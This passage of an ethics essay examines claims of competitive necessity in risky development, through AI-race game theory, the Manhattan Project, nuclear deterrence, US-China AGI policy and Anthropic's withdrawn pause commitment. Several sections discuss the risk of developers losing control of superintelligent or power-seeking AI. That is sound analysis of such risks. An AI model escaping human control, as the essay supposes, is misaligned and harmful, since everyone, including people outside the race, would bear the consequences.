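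Next, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the others, since rivals might steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, because a state whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or not. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races.

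Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because states that cooperate could reduce the dangers further and become less likely to fight. A state whose rival holds back now gets 5 by holding back too and only 3 by racing, which makes the contest an assurance game. If we again treat the numbers as real amounts, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do so. The exact figure has no significance, but states in this game disagree about how likely a rival is to hold back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma racing is the selfish choice however much they trust each other.

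Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven's *The Selfish Moratorium* reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. A missile mainly harms the enemy, but a superintelligence that escaped control would also threaten its developer. The essay argues that treating the contest as a prisoner's dilemma assumes that the harm from losing control would be smaller than the benefit of winning. If a state thinks the harm would be great enough, a moratorium can be in its own interest. The essay concedes that states might still fail to agree on one because they could not trust each other or verify compliance.

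Each state's behaviour depends on how much harm it expects. A government that thinks its engineers will keep control may believe it is in a prisoner's dilemma, while its more worried rival believes it is in an assurance game.

The argument is also much weaker when only outsiders are in danger. A's executives don't live below the plant, so they would lose money and perhaps their liberty in an explosion, but not their lives. If they care only about A's profits and expect to escape most of the liability, they may really be in a prisoner's dilemma. The residents then can't rely on the executives' self-interest for protection, and must depend on law or on the executives' willingness to give weight to other people's lives.

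### Helping to cause the race

An obvious objection to the argument from self-interest is that if the rival is going to race anyway, most of the danger will exist whatever one does, and racing at least reduces the chance that the rival will win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think no state is ever in this position, because no rival is guaranteed to race and holding back makes a rival less likely to do so.

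Racing can persuade a rival that it must race to avoid domination. A state that holds back can still try to change its rival's mind by offering an agreement or threatening a penalty. The table of payoffs assumes instead that A's choice has no effect on B's. If it does have an effect, a selfish player may do better to hold back even with the original payoffs. For example, suppose B is 90% likely to race if A races, but only 20% likely if A holds back. Racing then gives A an average payoff of 2.2, and holding back gives it 2.4.

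A's haste endangers outsiders more when it also makes B more likely to hurry. Suppose B is 80% likely to hurry if A hurries, but 40% likely if A is careful. The town can expect about 726 deaths if A hurries and 318 if A is careful. A's haste therefore adds about 410 deaths on average, compared with fewer than 300 if B's choice were fixed. If A's director defends her haste by saying that B is 80% likely to hurry, she is citing a probability that would be 40% if she were careful.

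*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary company, OpenMind, that is creating Emma, a digital copy of a human brain. OpenMind deceives, confines and repeatedly alters Emma to make her safe and useful. It might argue that if it took the time to treat her well, less ethical companies would capture the market and treat such minds far worse. Bradley and Saad call this reasoning "perversely self-fulfilling", because companies that all accepted it would create the competition they fear, much of which would disappear if they all rejected it.

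They concede that this may not be decisive, because a self-fulfilling prediction can still be true. A company whose rivals are already racing cannot stop them by noticing that everyone is reasoning badly. But a company that helped start the race has a weaker claim to necessity than one that joined reluctantly. Similarly, a state cannot plead necessity under international law if it contributed to the emergency.

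Bradley and Saad also say that OpenMind, as the front-runner, has a special burden not to contribute to a dangerous race. They don't develop the point, and their example concerns harm to digital minds, but the claim is also plausible when the risk falls on human outsiders. A leader often loses less by slowing down than its rivals would. If A is 14 months ahead of B, it can take the extra year to build the safer plant and still open first. Rivals also judge how fast they must go by watching the leader. But a leader with only a week's advantage can't do much with it, and a reckless competitor in second place may be more dangerous than a careful leader. So the burden should depend on how large the lead is and how much influence it gives the leader.

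### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each participant played a technology company competing against one other.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Each earned 1 unit if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance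 of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers expected people to play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and expected people's general willingness to gamble to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group.

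The findings about racing come from later, exploratory analyses. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, depending on the statistical model. In the preplanned analysis, which also accounted for differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

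The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one model, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had just played safe, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to take risks.

Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations don't show that one move caused the next, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game. The study gives some support to the idea that unsafe conduct provokes more of it. But a player's setback hurt no one else, so the results don't show how readily people would endanger others to keep up.

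### A model of reckless competition

The economist Mattias Polborn models a different kind of danger. In Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, several players develop the same technology, and each decides how recklessly to do it. Somewhere there is a threshold that nobody knows, and if any player crosses it, a catastrophe destroys them all. A player who takes more risk also has a better chance of winning if they survive. Each player's expected payoff is

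(1 − *F*) × *w* × *π* − *F*,

where *F* is the chance of catastrophe, *w* is the player's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and *π* is the value of winning compared with the cost of catastrophe, which is set at 1.

In a competition where the chance of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless player, anyone more careful can take more risk and improve their chance of winning without making a catastrophe more likely. All players are therefore equally reckless in equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone. The player who values winning most determines how much restraint is possible, because that player has the strongest incentive to take more risk than the others. Maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, since a player who held back alone would be less likely to win and would not make anybody safer.

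In Polborn's numerical example, winning is worth only a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. If a technological lead helps moderately (an exponent of 3 in his formula for winning), two rational rivals still accept a 6.7% chance of catastrophe, even in the safest equilibrium. If a lead is nearly decisive (an exponent of 30), they accept 41.7%. With ten rivals, the figures fall to about 2.6% and 21.1%, because taking slightly more risk is less likely to beat nine competitors than one. The danger is greatest with two rivals, as long as nobody values winning more than avoiding catastrophe. A single developer would win anyway, so it would have no reason to take the risk.

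These results assume that players do not randomise their level of risk, and that the only disadvantage of holding back is a lower chance of winning. The model also counts only the players' own losses, not those of outsiders. A player who cared about outsiders would give winning less weight relative to avoiding catastrophe, but the player who cared least would still set the level of risk for everyone.

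### Unilateral and conditional restraint

A competitor who wants to behave well might adopt *unilateral restraint*, holding back whatever rivals do, or *conditional restraint*, holding back if rivals do too. If both plant owners practise unilateral restraint, the town faces 199 expected deaths. If both practise conditional restraint, it could face 199 or 784, because each owner might be waiting for the other to hold back first.

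Fernández Domingos and Han include two conditional strategies in a model of their experiment. One starts safe and the other starts unsafe, and both then copy the opponent's last move. Two players who start safe stay safe throughout, two who start unsafe are never safe, and a mixed pair take turns being unsafe. All of these players would hold back if their rivals did, so a competitor who promises only conditional restraint hasn't said how it will begin, which affects whether anyone ends up safe.

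Conditional restraint has the advantage of giving a rival a reason to be careful. If B knows that A will be careful whatever happens, B can hurry and take all the customers, but it can't count on doing so if A will match its haste. A defender could therefore argue that A protects the town better by threatening to hurry if B does than by promising never to hurry.

That might be true of the threat, but carrying it out is harder to justify. If B hurries anyway, A's retaliation adds 288 expected deaths among people who have done nothing to A. Hughes's objection to copying a rival's deceptive advertising applies here too. A may respond to B's haste with lower prices, a lawsuit or public criticism, none of which endangers the residents.

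An agent can more reasonably make its restraint conditional on a rival's when it does not already owe that restraint to outsiders. Suppose the residents have freely agreed to a plant with a 1% risk, and A could reduce the risk to 0.9% at enormous expense. A might fairly say that it will pay for this only if B does the same. But the residents have not agreed to the 4% risk of a hastily built plant, and B's willingness to impose such a risk on them does not change that.

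### When lone restraint would achieve nothing

The defender's best reply is that unilateral restraint may ruin whoever practises it and help nobody. The philosopher Kurt Baier, whom Green quotes, argued that the only reason to refrain is to avert the bad consequences. If other people's conduct makes those consequences unavoidable, he wrote, "there is no reason why I should make a sacrifice".

This applies in Polborn's model, because A's restraint makes nobody safer if all the developers are approaching the same hidden threshold and B will go as far as A would. It does not apply to the two plants, where A's restraint would save 288 lives on average even if B hurried. Before relying on this argument, A would need evidence that the danger works as it does in the model. Two laboratories might share one unknown flaw in their methods, but they might also have separate accidents, leak different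 secrets or lose control of different systems, and those risks add up as the plants' risks do.

Even in the model, Baier's argument permits A only to match the most reckless rival, because going further would increase the danger for everyone. So a company that tries to overtake its rivals by taking more risk than they do can't say that its conduct makes no difference.

A competitor that says "I would stop if they did" also owes some effort to find out whether they would. It should make a definite offer that states what it will do, what it asks of its rival and how each can check on the other. An offer without these details gives the rival nothing definite to accept and commits the competitor to nothing. The competitor should also take any precautions it can manage in the meantime, because they benefit outsiders even if the talks fail.

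Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that inspectors might learn sensitive information while verifying an agreement on AI, so researchers need to find ways to confirm compliance while revealing as little as possible. They think large computing centres are relatively easy to monitor, though more efficient methods of building AI could make those centres less important. A company that demands proof of its rivals' restraint should accept comparable inspection itself, because refusing would give them the same reason for distrust that it claims to have.

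Verification only shows whether someone has broken an agreement. Enforcement changes the incentives by penalising breaches, for example through economic sanctions. If every firm that hurried lost more in penalties than it gained in customers, A could be careful without giving B an advantage. A competitor that says rivalry gives it no choice should therefore support binding rules for all competitors. If it lobbies against such rules, it helps preserve the pressure it cites as its defence.

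Hobbes thought people need not keep the laws of nature when doing so would ruin them. But as Green points out, he also held that they may not break those laws once they have sufficient security that others will keep them. A competitor whose rivals accept a verified and enforceable agreement has that security, so it can no longer blame them if it keeps racing.

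## How governments have used the claim, from the atomic bomb to AI

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, began with a claim of self-protection about as strong as such claims get. Germany was conquering its neighbours, a German chemist had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. A verified agreement with Hitler was also impossible.

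In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German scientists were as clever and well informed as American ones. This was reasonable, but the warning also helped his case for a larger American programme. German officials understood the possibilities, but at about the same time they decided that a bomb would take an immense effort, more than they could easily spare, and gave it low priority.

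Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years of its programme and $1.8 billion in the next three. So nearly all of the spending came after its competitor, Germany, had given up trying to build one.

### What officials knew by late 1944

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic programme was making no serious progress. It could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and it saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that this evidence was indirect and negative, and that he could not accept the conclusion as final while there were definite possibilities that it was wrong. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson,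 told a few members of Congress that they were probably in a race with the enemy. When he briefed some of them again in June, he spoke of the race in the past tense.

In November 1944 the Alsos Mission, a unit of Allied officers and scientists searching for German nuclear research, captured papers in Strasbourg. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, wrote years later that the papers were "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. He seems to have been less sure at the time. Groves was not fully convinced until the following spring, when the Allies had seized the remaining German materials and scientists.

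Groves's caution is understandable, because wrongly ruling out a German bomb would have been terrible. But nobody can prove that a secret project does not exist, so by his standard almost nothing short of Germany's defeat could have shown that the race was over.

After the bombing of Hiroshima, the Manhattan Project's publicists played up the race with Germany because it made a good story and seemed to justify the American programme, according to *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015).

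### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He had joined solely because he believed that only the threat of retaliation with an Allied bomb could stop Germany from using one (his explanation is reproduced in Miller (2005), *Leaving Manhatten Project*). He never intended the Allies to use theirs, even against Germany.

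In March 1944 Rotblat heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousands every day. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. He said in an interview, quoted in the biographical account *Joseph Rotblat*, that he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut to a bomb. When he learned at the end of 1944 that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

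*Rotblat Account* lists the reasons Rotblat's colleagues gave for staying on the bomb project. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

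None of these reasons involves Germany. They may still be good reasons, but each has to justify the remaining work by itself. Using the bomb to end the war with Japan meant killing civilians to shorten a war, and people would have to judge the argument for it on that basis. Competitive necessity did not apply, because Japan was nowhere near having a bomb. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told President Roosevelt in 1943 that the emphasis of the programme would shift if the target were Japan and not Germany.

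The Soviet Union was a more plausible rival, but it was far behind. Ord reports that its programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. He also describes the dramatic success of Soviet spies in the American and British programmes, so the Manhattan Project helped to create the competitor that later American governments would cite.

A government that relies on a prediction about a rival therefore has to keep testing it. If the prediction proves wrong, the government must either stop or find another reason that justifies the remaining risks. It should also let people inside the programme say so when the prediction is wrong. The security officers at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his colleagues could not consider his reason when they decided whether to stay. Forty years later he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if a similar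 situation arose.

### Whether the test could destroy the world

Scientists on the Manhattan Project also considered a danger to everyone on Earth. The physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air and spread the reaction. It could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air radiated it away. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin calculated both rates at a range of temperatures. Where they were uncertain, they chose the assumption that made the danger look worse, and they still found that the air would always lose energy faster than it gained it.

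Their report nevertheless ends with the caveat that the argument's complexity and its lack of a satisfactory experimental basis make "further work on the subject highly desirable". Häggström finds this less than reassuring, since the project went ahead with the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. He implies that those in charge had the report before the test, but it is dated August 1946. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* says that by the time of Trinity, when Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on the end of the world, physicists already knew it could not happen. The caveat is therefore weak evidence of recklessness, though it does show that careful scientists still wanted better data a year after the test.

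The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, and that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. With a world population of roughly 2.3 billion, that chance equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Buck's account may not be exact, but if it is even roughly right, Compton thought there was a limit to the risk that competing with Germany could justify, even though he had warned that Germany might bomb America in 1943.

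The argument for accepting the danger also changed. In 1942 the Allies could have made a replacement claim, that Germany would soon explode the same kind of bomb and expose the world to the same danger. By the day of the Trinity test, Germany had been defeated for almost ten weeks and no other country was close to a test. The project's leaders could have waited for better measurements without anyone else taking the risk in the meantime. People were still dying in the war with Japan, which was a reason not to wait, but one unrelated to a rival bomb.

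### Nuclear deterrence

Rotblat remarked in 1985 that supporters of nuclear deterrence were using the same argument he had used during the war. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening terrible retaliation. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities, and each justified its weapons by pointing to the other's.

This endangered both civilians in the rival's cities and people in neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland. The civilians in the rival's cities were citizens of a competitor, though few Soviet citizens had any say in their government's policy. The neutral countries had no part in the competition, but in a nuclear war fallout would have drifted across their borders, and smoke from burning cities might have ruined harvests in countries where no bomb had fallen.

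John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez made the most thorough case against deterrence in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that Western policy depended on a threat to kill Soviet civilians, whether in strikes traded city for city or in a final retaliation. They held that it is wrong to intend to kill innocent people, and that a conditional intention is still an intention. On this view, a man who resolves to murder his neighbour's children if the neighbour attacks him does wrong even if the neighbour never attacks.

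Finnis and his co-authors rejected the argument that a government might only be bluffing. A president could privately resolve never to fire, but deterrence depends on thousands of officers who are ready to obey him and on voters who support the threat. They accepted that the Soviet Union was dangerous and that giving up the deterrent might lead to Soviet domination, but they still thought the West should give it up, unilaterally if necessary. They also denied that anyone could settle the question by adding up consequences, because there was no common scale on which to compare a nuclear war with the loss of freedom.

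The American philosopher Gregory Kavka rejected the principle that it is always wrong to intend a wrongful act. In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), he described a situation in which retaliation would be wrong and pointless, but the sincere intention to retaliate would probably prevent a great evil. The intention has good effects whether or not anyone carries it out, so Kavka thought forming it could be right. He also thought that threatening and endangering innocent people need not be wrong if the danger was proportionate to what the threat prevented.

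The American Catholic bishops took a position between these in *The Challenge of Peace* (1983). They condemned any attack on civilians, even in retaliation, but accepted deterrence on strict conditions. A country could keep nuclear weapons only to stop others from using them, had to be content with enough to deter rather than seek superiority, and had to treat deterrence as a step towards disarmament. Critics asked how a deterrent could work if nobody was allowed to carry out the threat. The bishops' conditions are still useful because they distinguish a government that maintains a balance while trying to end the danger from one that is trying to win.

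In "Missiles and Morals" (1982), Douglas Lackey compared the consequences of American nuclear superiority, rough equality with the Soviet Union, and unilateral nuclear disarmament. Disarmament might make a Soviet attack or blackmail more likely, but it would rule out an all-out war between two nuclear powers, by far the worst outcome. Lackey concluded that disarmament had the best expected results for humanity.

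Kavka argued instead that when we can rank the probabilities but not estimate them reliably, we should minimise the chance of *any* disaster. In an invented example, deterrence carries a 2% chance of a war that kills 500 million people, and disarmament a 10% chance of an attack that kills 50 million. Kavka's rule favours deterrence, because 2% is less than 10%. Lackey's approach favours disarmament, because the expected death toll is five million, compared with ten million under deterrence.

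Kavka's rule is worse for neutral countries than it looks. If 100 million of the deaths in the larger war would be in neutral countries, the expected number of deaths there under deterrence is two million, and those countries have no control over either arsenal. A defender could reply that the balance of power protected neutral countries too. Austria, for example, might not have stayed independent if the Soviet Union had dominated Europe. That reply is admissible in principle under Hansson's test of a fair system of risk-taking, but it is much less convincing for someone in Paraguay than for someone in Austria.

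Finnis's objection is also weaker when applied to neutral countries. No one aimed missiles at Zurich, so its residents' deaths would have been a side effect, which the rule against *intending* to kill the innocent does not directly cover. Those residents would have to object to the risk imposed on them instead. The same will be true of people endangered by AI, since no government building it intends to lose control of it.

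### The survival of a state

In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave the United Nations General Assembly an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court held that either would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But it said it could not conclude definitively whether they would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges divided seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, carried it with his casting vote. Three of the seven opposing judges voted against it because they thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in every case.

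Governments can easily read the opinion as permission. Bedjaoui warned against this, writing that the court's inability to go further did not leave the door ajar for the legality of nuclear weapons. The question the court left open is also narrow, since it concerns a state defending its existence, not one afraid of falling behind in a technology. The court said that the law of neutrality applies whatever weapons a war involves, but did not explain what a state fighting for survival would owe to the people of a neutral country downwind. Walzer's doctrine of supreme emergency has much the same gap.

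The judges agreed unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. The opinion left room for states to plead survival, but it also required them to work towards disarmament, which would make that plea unnecessary.

### The argument from democratic victory

In 2022 Ord hoped that new technologies such as AI would not produce the arms-race dynamic of the 1940s, because the world was not on the brink of total war and these technologies were not weapons. Two years later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. *Against racing to AGI* quotes the plan's statement that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies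 win this race".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest argument for this view in a series of essays in June 2024. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and he thinks China could still get there first, so "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He answers worries about safety by arguing that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to make its systems safe when the most dangerous work begins. It could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

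Much of this argument is about democratic countries protecting themselves. A broader, moral version holds that a democracy's victory would be better for everyone, including people outside the competing countries. Elections, courts and a free press make a democratic government less likely to abuse overwhelming power. It might leave other countries alone, or help them become freer. A dictatorship with the same technology might never fall, because it would no longer need soldiers and police who could turn against it. And if AGI can cure diseases and make everyone richer, it matters a great deal who decides how to share the benefits.

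This is a worse-actor claim, and it does not depend on favouring one's own country, so an Indian or a Brazilian could accept it. It also passes the simplest test of universalisability, since an American who makes it can agree that any democracy may race against any dictatorship. The difficulty, as Lichtenberg found with rogue states, is that the country making the claim also judges which side is better. But many people outside the United States would agree with that judgement, and there is a real difference between a democracy and a dictatorship.

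But the claim also has to establish that racing makes a good outcome more likely, once we count the ways both sides could lose.

### A danger that the winner shares

If developers lose control of a superintelligent system, it makes little difference whose system it was. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes losing control more likely. It leaves less time and money for research on making AI do what people want, and it encourages secrecy, which makes the danger harder to discuss publicly. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Compton, if Buck reported him correctly, would rather have fallen behind than accept such a risk.

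People disagree about how likely developers are to lose control of AI. Rose Hadshar, in a review that Rendall and colleagues cite, found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. So the argument from democratic victory has to be tested with a range of figures. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a democracy faces these chances.

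| Outcome | If it holds back | If it races |
|---|---|---|
| Developers lose control | 5% | 15% |
| The dictatorship dominates | 30% | 15% |
| The democracy dominates | 0% | 70% |
| Nobody dominates | 65% | 0% |

Racing halves the chance that the dictatorship will dominate but triples the chance of losing control. Someone who has no objection to the democracy dominating should favour racing only if domination by the dictatorship would be more than two-thirds as bad as losing control. If losing control means that everyone dies, that condition is hard to meet, because people living under a dictatorship can still hope to outlast it.

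Aschenbrenner could object that the figures assume a rival that becomes more careful when the democracy does. If China would race regardless, the chance of losing control might be 15% either way, and holding back would only help the dictatorship. This is his best reply, but it makes his argument depend on how China would respond, which is a question of fact.

His proposal to use up part of the lead later is less convincing. Rendall and colleagues point out that it assumes the United States can reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war, and can then either intimidate China into accepting a safety regime or disarm it without unacceptable harm. It also assumes that the American government would want to use the lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for the problem. An administration that says it can't slow down now would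 find it even harder later, with its advantage within reach and a rival close behind.

An AI race could also cause a war before any country had won the race. Rendall and colleagues worry that racing would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system for launching a retaliatory strike. AI programmes are harder to measure than missile arsenals, so two countries might each think they were stronger. A country that saw its rival's systems improving very quickly might attack while it still could. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be especially dangerous. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that leaders would start a preventive war, including that both countries have nuclear weapons. But even a small chance of nuclear war is a large risk for countries outside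 the race.

### Countries outside the race

Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live in neither the United States nor China. They would share the danger of losing control of AI and much of the danger of war, but they cannot vote for either government. Americans might reasonably expect an American victory to do them no harm, but people elsewhere have less reason to expect this for themselves, because a dominant foreign power would not have to answer to them, however well it treated its own citizens.

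This makes a large difference in the illustration above. If a country outside the race thinks domination by the democracy would be even 7% or 8% as bad as losing control, it should prefer the democracy to hold back, even if it considers domination by the dictatorship as bad as losing control. When the democracy holds back, there is a 65% chance that nobody dominates the outside country, and racing removes that chance. If the risk of losing control is 15% whether or not the democracy races, the outside country has more reason to support racing, and should do so if it thinks domination by the democracy would be less than about a fifth as bad as domination by the dictatorship.

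A democracy that won the race might not stay democratic either. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could give the same power to a dictator within the United States. The case for a democratic victory assumes that elections and courts would restrain the winner, but a government with AI police and soldiers might be able to ignore both.

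A democracy could address these objections by promising other countries a share of the benefits and some control over the technology, and by letting inspectors check that it kept its word. If it claims to be racing on the world's behalf, it is fair to ask whether it has made such an offer. Without one, it is asking other countries to trust a government they did not choose to be generous once it no longer needs them.

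### Whether there is a race to win

Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Its government does not state that aim in public, and neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The researchers quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States, many of them in the technology industry, have constructed almost all of the story of such a race. China could have a secret programme, but a government that relied on that possibility alone would be repeating Groves's reasoning of January 1944.

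American policy has not consistently treated the race as a matter of survival either. Washington has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and now allows exports of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions. A government that believed the free world would fall if China caught up would be unlikely to let companies sell China the chips that could help it do so. There may be good commercial or diplomatic reasons for the sales, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that only speed can save the country.

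Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe the United States is. American officials would then have helped create the rival they cite, which would weaken their claim of necessity.

### Talks and refusals to slow down

Those who say there is no alternative to racing usually mean that no agreement with China would work, and there are serious reasons to think so. Rendall and colleagues question whether states would accept the inspections needed to verify a moratorium. Proposals for an international agency or monopoly face some of the obstacles that defeated plans for international control of atomic energy after 1945. A deal between two governments would also not bind everyone trying to build AGI. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

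Governments can also reduce risk without an agreement. Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share AI safety research with each other, because no state gains when a rival loses control of its systems. During the Cold War arms race, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so without a disarmament treaty and without trusting Soviet leaders. A government that wanted to protect outsiders could share AI safety methods in the same way, even if it thought a wider agreement was unlikely.

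In September 2026, when heads of AI companies called for slower development, President Trump played down the idea. He wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was leading China and everyone else. Being ahead weakens a claim of necessity, because a leading country can give up some time without losing its place, as the leader of the two chemical firms could. Its government therefore needs to explain how long the lead is and why none of it can be used for safety.

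After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement. The next day, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

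Neither side has promised to restrain its development, and the dialogue may produce nothing more than a telephone line. But it is hard to maintain that China cannot be talked to while the dialogue is under way, and a state that pleads necessity has to show that it had no other way to protect itself. Nobody will know whether mutual restraint is possible until the United States has made China a specific offer and China has refused it or broken its word.

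Trump's remark could mean that the United States will not slow down alone, which leaves open slowing down if China does too. If it means that the United States will not slow down even if China does, then China is no longer the reason for racing. The administration may have other reasons, such as economic growth or the medical benefits of AI, but it would have to use those to justify endangering the rest of the world. The scientists at Los Alamos likewise had to justify their work on other grounds once Germany was out of the race.

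## How AI developers use the claim

Politicians usually say "we have no choice" in speeches, but the companies that build advanced AI have written versions of this claim into their safety policies. In these policies, a developer lists dangerous abilities its systems might acquire, such as helping people make biological weapons, and promises precautions to match. Because a company has time to draft its policy carefully, the clauses about competitors are a fair test of the claim.

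### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up with them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The commitment was unilateral and applied whether or not other developers stopped.

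Version 3.0 dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July, Anthropic argues that the total danger from AI depends on every developer. If one of them paused while others went ahead without strong protections, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore now keeps one list of precautions it expects to take whatever its rivals do, and a more ambitious list for the whole industry. It says of the precautions on the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

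The claim that a pause by Anthropic would make outsiders less safe is a worse-actor claim, and the existence of careless rivals is not enough to support it. If those rivals would build the same systems at the same speed whatever Anthropic did, Anthropic's own systems would only add to the danger. Anthropic therefore has to show how its continued development makes other companies' systems less dangerous.

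Anthropic's main justification for continuing to compete is safety research, but a pause in training new models would not end that research. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Researchers could spend a long time studying them. After a year or two, though, rivals might have systems that behave quite differently, and Anthropic might have lost the revenue and staff it needs for research. The safety argument is therefore weak against a three-month pause and much stronger against a three-year one.

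Timing is also a problem, because Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", though it thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Under international law, a state that pleads necessity has to show that the danger is imminent. A similar requirement seems reasonable for a company, which could keep its promise and add an exception for when a reckless rival does pull ahead.

In a sense Anthropic already had such an exception. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal defence of the change, points out that the company could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A comment on it replies that the old text read as an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic could have written a conditional one if it had meant to. The reply seems right, because "I'll stop, though I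 may change my mind" is a weak promise to stop, but still a different promise from "I'll stop if you do".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for withdrawing the commitment openly instead of quietly breaking it later. This openness counts in the company's favour, since a promise that nobody intends to keep gives outsiders false comfort, but it doesn't make imposing the risk permissible.

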